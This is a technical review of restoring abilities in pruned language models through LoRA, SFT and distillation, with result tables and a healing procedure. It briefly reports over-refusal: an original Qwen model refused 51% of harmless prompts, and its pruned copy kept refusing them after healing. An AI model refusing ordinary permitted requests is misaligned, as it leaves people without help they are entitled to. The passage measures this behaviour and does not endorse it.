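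Retention of different abilities is harder to compare when only some of the tests include examples in the prompt. Martra's MMLU and GSM8K prompts contained five examples, while IFEval gives the model only the request, so part of any difference in retention could come from the examples. Scoring the original and compressed models with and without examples would show how much of the loss depends on them. *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Quantized LLMs* (2024) scores its 3-bit and 4-bit models both ways.

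Examples in the prompt are more useful when requests are predictable. If a program always extracts the same fields from invoices, its developer can include a sample invoice with the correct output in every prompt, though this makes the input longer. The developer of a general assistant can't prepare an example for every combination of length, layout and wording that users might request.

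## Restoring instruction-following with fine-tuning

Healing, or fine-tuning a model after pruning, changes the weights once, whereas a developer who relies on examples in the prompt has to supply them with every request. Healing usually restores part of the instruction-following lost to pruning. In four small models, training on one million tokens brought IFEval retention to between 0.58 and 0.71. The results for a 3B model were weaker, and one version of it did not improve at all.

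### How healing works

Healing starts with a set of prompts, such as the 52,000 general instructions in Alpaca or the training problems of GSM8K. For SFT, each prompt needs a target answer. People, a larger model, or the unpruned version of the same model can write it. The developer then decides which weights to train and for how many tokens, which can range from about a million to tens of billions.

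Training every weight takes a lot of memory, so many studies use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, $B$ has 2,048 rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and 2,048 columns, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. With $r=16$, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 4.2 million in the matrix. QLoRA saves more memory by storing the frozen matrix in 4 bits during training.

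SFT and distillation differ in what the pruned model, the student, has to match. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_t\log p_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the next token, and KL measures how far apart they are. Suppose the target answer begins with "Paris", and the teacher gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and "The" 0.2. On this example, SFT pushes the student's probability for "Paris" toward 1. Distillation pushes it toward 0.7 and keeps "The" as a likely alternative.

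In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answer and the teacher provides its own probabilities for each token, so the student learns from situations that its own errors create. Researchers use the term "distillation" inconsistently, however, and "self-data distillation" is SFT on answers that the unpruned model helped generate.

### Distilling a pruned 3B model

Salim and colleagues retrained their pruned versions of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by on-policy distillation, with Gemma 3 12B Instruct as the teacher. They trained all the weights on 1.5 million tokens from Alpaca, 1.5 million from GSM8K, or both sets together. The table gives IFEval scores before and after distillation on Alpaca, with a column for each calibration text used in pruning. The unpruned model scores 0.764.

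| Pruning ratio | GSM8K problems | BookCorpus | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.709 → 0.711 | 0.702 → 0.682 | 0.735 → 0.737 |
| 20% | 0.644 → 0.673 | 0.642 → 0.643 | 0.667 → 0.680 |
| 30% | 0.546 → 0.580 | 0.532 → 0.504 | 0.532 → 0.543 |
| 40% | 0.377 → 0.474 | 0.403 → 0.396 | 0.408 → 0.457 |
| 50% | 0.309 → 0.403 | 0.281 → 0.281 | 0.305 → 0.343 |

The models calibrated on GSM8K gained the most. At 50% pruning, distillation recovered about a fifth of the IFEval score that the GSM8K-calibrated model had lost. The model calibrated on books gained nothing, although its score before distillation was only 0.03 lower. Two pruned models with similar IFEval scores can therefore differ greatly in how much they recover.

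On-policy training may explain part of this difference. The half-pruned model calibrated on books gave far more degenerate answers to mathematics problems than the one calibrated on GSM8K. If a student mostly writes repetitive text, the teacher's probabilities mostly apply to that text, and the student sees few good answers. Training both models on answers written in advance would test this. Salim and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the smaller changes in the table could be due to chance.

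The choice of healing data also affected recovery. In the half-pruned model calibrated on GSM8K, distillation raised IFEval to 0.403 with Alpaca, 0.376 with Alpaca and GSM8K together, and only 0.321 with GSM8K alone. Salim and colleagues conclude that instruction data work best for recovery, though the benefit to the overall average was just 0.010.

These results count against their view that much of the loss on other tasks comes from failing to answer in the expected form. If that view were right, restoring instruction-following should also raise the mathematics score. But in the model with the largest IFEval gain at 50% pruning, GSM8K accuracy fell slightly, from 0.196 to 0.177. Even training on GSM8K data raised it only to 0.209.

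Healing worked slightly better after pruning than before it. Pruning first gave the higher average score in 31 of 45 matched pairs, by a mean of 0.009. The difference can be larger on IFEval. With the mixed calibration text at 50% pruning, distillation on Alpaca gave an IFEval score of 0.343 when done after pruning and 0.288 when done before.

Salim and colleagues also tried SFT on 2.5 million tokens, but none of the ten runs changed the average score by more than 0.001. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was $10^{-6}$. Shrestha and colleagues used a rate twenty times as high when they trained all the weights of their pruned models. The weights in the SFT runs probably barely moved, and Salim and colleagues did not measure IFEval afterward, so we can't tell from their study whether SFT or distillation is better for instruction-following.

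### Healing four small models

After pruning whole layers from their four small instruct models, Dhoka and colleagues healed them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collected about 1,300 prompts for each of six pools: JSON output, function calls, instructions with a checkable constraint, mathematics, safety and general requests. The unpruned version of each model wrote the answers. For JSON, function calls, constraints and mathematics, a program discarded answers with errors such as invalid JSON or a wrong final number. Up to 1,000 examples per pool remained.

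They trained LoRA corrections in every layer and divided the tokens equally among the pools. The table shows IFEval retention, averaged over three training runs for the healed models.

| Model | Before healing | After 1M tokens | After 4.48M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

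Most of the improvement came within the first million tokens, or 239 to 371 weight updates. Training on more than four times as many tokens raised scores by another 0.01 to 0.07, less than the uncertainty of about 0.1 on a single score. Instruction-following still stayed well below its original level.

Three other abilities recovered very differently. The next table gives their retention before healing and after one million tokens.

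| Model | Function calling | JSON output | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00 → 0.88 | 0.06 → 1.49 | 0.07 → 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.54 | 0.04 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.21 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05 → 0.93 | 0.21 → 0.90 | 0.06 → 0.15 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.04 → 0.97 | 0.49 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.21 |

How badly pruning damages an ability is a poor guide to how much of it healing will restore. Function calling collapsed in every model but recovered almost completely in three of them. Instruction-following survived pruning better than most abilities, but after healing on one million tokens, only mathematics had lower retention in Llama, SmolLM2 and OLMo, and only mathematics and function calling did in Qwen.

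A likely reason is that function calls have one narrow format, which a few hundred examples can teach. IFEval's constraints are much more varied, and the healing prompts contained only ten types, one per prompt. Even if the model learned those ten perfectly, its performance on many IFEval prompts would still depend on the abilities it kept after pruning.

The healing data also resemble the tests. The mathematics pool is the GSM8K training set, and the JSON and constraint pools imitate the corresponding benchmarks. Dhoka and colleagues warn that their results may overstate recovery on other tasks that need the same abilities. Llama's JSON retention of 1.49 shows the problem most clearly. Its score rose from 0.32 before pruning to about 0.48 after healing, which is more than recovery alone could produce, so healing must have taught it something the unpruned model did poorly.

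### Which data and which weights

Some methods give more fine-tuning data to the abilities that pruning damaged most. In *PASER* (2026), He, Yin and colleagues group the available instructions into clusters and estimate how much pruning has damaged the model on each. They divide the data budget in proportion to that damage, then select examples within each cluster. Dhoka and colleagues tested the idea of proportional allocation, but not the full method, with one million tokens. IFEval retention was 0.66 for Llama, 0.56 for Qwen, 0.68 for SmolLM2 and 0.73 for OLMo, all within 0.02 of the results from dividing the data equally.

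They also tested a planner that first runs 21 short trial heals. For each ability, it fits a curve which, in simplified form, is

$$r(x)=r_0+a\,(1-e^{-x/\tau}),$$

where $r_0$ is retention before healing, $x$ is the number of useful tokens, $a$ is the most that healing can add, and $\tau$ sets how quickly it adds it. The weakness of this approach is visible in the formula. When $x$ is much smaller than $\tau$, the curve is almost the straight line $r_0+(a/\tau)x$. A short trial then reveals the ratio $a/\tau$ but not the final gain $a$, so it cannot distinguish an ability that recovers slowly from one that will never recover.

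The planner overestimated Llama's recovery in mathematics and underestimated SmolLM2's. It predicted that Llama would recover fully after 4.48 million tokens, but actual retention was 0.58. It predicted almost no gain for SmolLM2, whose retention reached 0.34.

Its effect on instruction-following was mixed. Compared with equal division at one million tokens, IFEval retention was higher for Llama (0.76) and SmolLM2 (0.78) but lower for OLMo (0.67). The trials used another 3.48 million tokens. Models given ordinary healing with the same total number of tokens did about as well on average across the six abilities, and usually better on mathematics.

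The choice of which weights to train mattered more. Dhoka and colleagues compared LoRA corrections in all layers with direct training of only the last three layers, using the same data. They averaged retention over the six abilities, counting any value above 1 as 1. The two methods scored about the same for Llama, but in the other three models the average was 0.05 to 0.18 lower when only the last layers were trained. In all four models, a trial of 300,000 tokens per method was enough to identify the better method.

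Training all the weights has no clear advantage over training adapters. Shrestha and colleagues removed seven layers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and fine-tuned it both ways on the same answers. Average retention on four generation tasks was 0.468 with QLoRA and 0.484 with full training. This comparison comes from layer pruning, where a correction in every layer may help the remaining layers adjust to the missing ones.

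### Answers written by the unpruned model

Answers in ordinary fine-tuning datasets differ in style from the model's own, and are often shorter or organized differently. A pruned model trained on them has to learn a new style while it relearns how to follow instructions. Training on the unpruned model's answers avoids this, because they are close to what the model would have written before it was pruned.

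*Self-Data Distillation for Recovering Quality in Pruned Large Language Models* (2024), by Thangarasa, Venkatesh and colleagues, compares the two kinds of data on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. According to Shrestha and colleagues, methods of this type have the original model rewrite the dataset's answers. Thangarasa and colleagues found that fine-tuning the pruned model on the rewritten answers beat ordinary SFT at every pruning level they tested. The benefit was clearest with 50,000 mathematics examples. In that case, when more than four layers had been removed, accuracy was 5–10% higher than without fine-tuning.

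Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then fine-tuned the pruned model on Dolci, a dataset of about 90,000 examples. They used only the dataset's prompts and discarded its answers. The table gives retention on the four generation tasks.

| Answers | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the dataset | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
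| From the unpruned model | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test programming, and XSUM tests news summarization. Scores improved on all four tasks, but more than half of the average gain came from XSUM. Without seeing the summaries, we can't tell whether they became more accurate or mainly returned to a form that suits the test. Mistral's XSUM retention stayed below 0.11 with either kind of answer, so the benefit does not extend to every model.

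Fine-tuning a pruned model on the original model's answers can also reproduce the original's faults. In Dhoka and colleagues' tests, the original Qwen model refused 51% of harmless prompts. After healing on the original's answers, including safety examples, the pruned model refused 59% of them after one million tokens and 52% after 4.48 million. When the planner left out the safety pool, the pruned model refused only 6% of harmless prompts, but it also refused just 50% of unsafe ones, compared with 97% for the original.

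Training on the original model's text predates these pruning studies. For their one-bit version of LLaMA-7B, Xu and colleagues had the original model generate 132,000 texts of up to 2,048 tokens. They then distilled its token probabilities and internal activations into the compressed model over 50 passes through the data, or up to 13.5 billion tokens. The few sample answers they printed cannot show how much SFT restored.

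### Abilities that resist healing

Shrestha and colleagues trained pruned models on mathematics under unusually favorable conditions. They updated all the weights of three models with seven or eight layers removed. The training data had nearly 54,000 examples, with eight answers from the unpruned model for every GSM8K training problem.

| Model | Original | Pruned | Best after healing | Correct training answers |
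|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% | 86.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% | 42.6% |

Qwen and Llama remained far below their original scores even though most of their training answers were correct. Mistral's training answers were much worse, which may partly explain its weak result.

More data did not solve the problem either. Healing the pruned Qwen model on a million answers, about ten times the usual number, raised GSM8K retention from 0.33 to 0.54. But it lowered retention on MBPP+ and XSUM, so the average over the four generation tasks rose only from 0.468 to 0.480.

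The loss that remains after healing goes beyond the form of the answers. When Qwen had to predict only the first digit of the answer to a simple arithmetic problem, pruning lowered its accuracy from 96% to 37%, and healing raised it to 74%. Accuracy at supplying one missing closing bracket recovered even less, falling from 85% to 40% after pruning and rising only to 49.5% after healing.

Shrestha and colleagues had a language model classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the original Qwen model and 100 from the healed one, which gives a rough idea of what remains wrong after healing. Format and extraction failures made up 18% of the original model's errors and 6% of the healed model's. Logic errors made up about two thirds of each.

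These shares are easy to misread because the healed model makes far more errors. If it is the version that scored 29.4% on GSM8K, logic errors rose from about 7% of all problems to 47%, and purely arithmetic errors rose from 1.5% to 16%. Format failures rose from 2% to 4%, so they explain little of the remaining loss. The audit did not include the pruned model before healing, so it cannot show how many format failures healing removed.

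Lighter pruning worked better than longer healing. With two layers removed instead of eight, the healed Llama model kept 86% of its average generation score instead of 63%, but it ran 13% faster than the original instead of 30%.

Shrestha and colleagues also healed Minitron-Depth, NVIDIA's model with half its layers removed. It still scored only 23.9% on GSM8K, although NVIDIA had already distilled it on about 94 billion tokens. Shrestha and colleagues note that the released version had not gone through the instruction-tuning stages that produced the model's published results. If von Rad and colleagues tested the same version, the missing stages could help explain its low IFBench score.

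None of these experiments measured IFEval scores, so they do not set a limit for instruction-following. But suitable data does not guarantee full recovery. Ding and colleagues' 8B model stayed well below its original IFEval score after 40% pruning, even when retrained on its original instruction data.

### Good ratings after heavy compression

*GeLaCo* (Ponce, Etchegoyhen and Del Ser, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its method merges neighboring layers instead of deleting them and uses an evolutionary search to choose which layers to merge. The researchers compressed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then fine-tuned it with two passes over LaMini, a large instruction dataset. Prometheus 2, a language model that grades answers, rated the compressed models' responses to 800 prompts on helpfulness and general instruction-following. The median rating was 4 with a quarter or half of the layers removed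 and 2 with three quarters removed.

A median rating of 4 after losing half the layers can be consistent with incomplete recovery on IFEval, because a judge can give a high rating to a clear, relevant answer that misses a word limit, while the same answer would fail IFEval's check. The medians also come only from healed models, so we can't tell from them how much healing contributed.

Ratings can also hide a loss of knowledge. Ponce and colleagues compressed the base version of the same model by half, then trained it on up to 10 billion tokens of educational web text. This training raised its MMLU score from 0.231 to 0.376, compared with 0.635 for the original model. After correction for guessing, the compressed model's score was about a third of the original's. The instruct model was trained differently, but it too may have lost more knowledge than its ratings suggest.

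### Restored ability or learned format

A higher score after healing can mean that the model has regained an ability or that it has learned how to score well on the test. *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the Liu of the 2-bit experiments) provides a clear example of the second. Setting half the weights of Gemma-4-12B to zero left its tool-use score unchanged at 51.6%, and SFT on tool-use data then raised it to 66.0%. Since pruning had not lowered the score, none of the gain can be recovery.

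Quantizing the same model to 4 bits lowered its tool-use score from 51.6% to 40.2%, and SFT then raised it to 67.0%. At most 11 of the 27 points gained can be recovery, since the rest put the score above the original model's.

Liu and colleagues also tested self-distillation, in which the compressed model generates answers and is trained to match the original model's probabilities on them. This brought the 4-bit model to 52.6%, close to the original score. In the pruned model, self-distillation on tool-use data raised MMLU from 55.2% to 62.7%, while SFT on the same data lowered it to 54.0%. This suggests self-distillation can restore abilities outside the training data. With science data, however, the two methods gave almost the same MMLU score, so the advantage does not hold for all training data. The paper's setup section still contains a note asking for confirmation, and the benchmarks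 do not include IFEval.

Fine-tuning can also make an ability seem lost when it isn't. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained an uncompressed 9B model on one subject after another. After tool-use training, its programming score fell from 67.3% to 9.3% because the model no longer wrote code in the right format. Training on mathematics then raised the score to 61.3%. A model that had forgotten how to program would be unlikely to relearn how from mathematics problems.

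For instruction-following, the best available control comes from Salim and colleagues. They applied the same distillation on Alpaca to the unpruned 3B model, and its IFEval score went from 0.764 to 0.748. The data therefore do not raise IFEval scores in general. Subtracting the change in the original from the change in the half-pruned model calibrated on GSM8K gives

$$(0.403-0.309)-(0.748-0.764)=0.110.$$

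Only the damaged model shows this gain, so recovery is the more plausible explanation. But the control cannot show whether the model regained its old way of following instructions or learned a new one.

Dhoka and colleagues report no such control, and their constraint pool was designed to resemble IFEval. Three further tests would help to interpret their gains:

- Healing the unpruned models on the same data would show how much of the gain is ordinary training for the test.
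- Comparing the constraint types that appeared in the healing data with those that did not would show whether the gain generalizes. The published predictions for individual prompts may already allow this.
- Removing the same layers from the base models and healing them on the same data would show whether anything from the original instruction tuning helps. If base and instruct models ended up with equal scores, healing would be teaching the ability from scratch.

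Internal activations are a less reliable guide to whether an ability has returned. Liu and colleagues compared the activations of their healed and original models using a similarity measure that ranges from 0 to 1. In the pruned model, self-distillation raised tool use by 9 points, but similarity fell from 0.67 to 0.54. They did not include SFT in the comparison for this model. In the 4-bit model, tool use and similarity both rose.

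### A procedure for healing a pruned model

1. Test the original and pruned models on written answers, including IFEval and mathematics. Two models with nearly equal IFEval scores before healing can recover very differently, as Salim and colleagues' half-pruned models did, so compare candidates after a short heal as well.
2. Include varied instructions in the healing data. Alpaca restored more instruction-following than GSM8K problems did. Keep some constraint types out of the data so that they can serve as a fair test.
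3. Let the unpruned model write the answers, and discard those that fail an automatic check. Its answers worked better than the dataset's in Shrestha and colleagues' Llama model. Check refusals separately, because Qwen's excessive refusals carried over.
4. Run a short trial for each choice of weights, starting with LoRA in all layers. In Dhoka and colleagues' models, 300,000 tokens were enough to find the better choice. Make sure that the learning rate is high enough to change the scores at all.
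5. Heal on about a million tokens, then continue only while the abilities that matter improve. Longer healing mostly helped mathematics, and it lowered SmolLM2's function-calling retention from 0.93 to 0.77.
6. Heal the unpruned model on the same data and compare the gains. Without this control, an improvement like the one in Gemma's tool use can pass for recovery.
7. If mathematics or code remains poor, prune less. Restoring six of the eight deleted layers helped Llama far more than ten times as much healing data helped Qwen.
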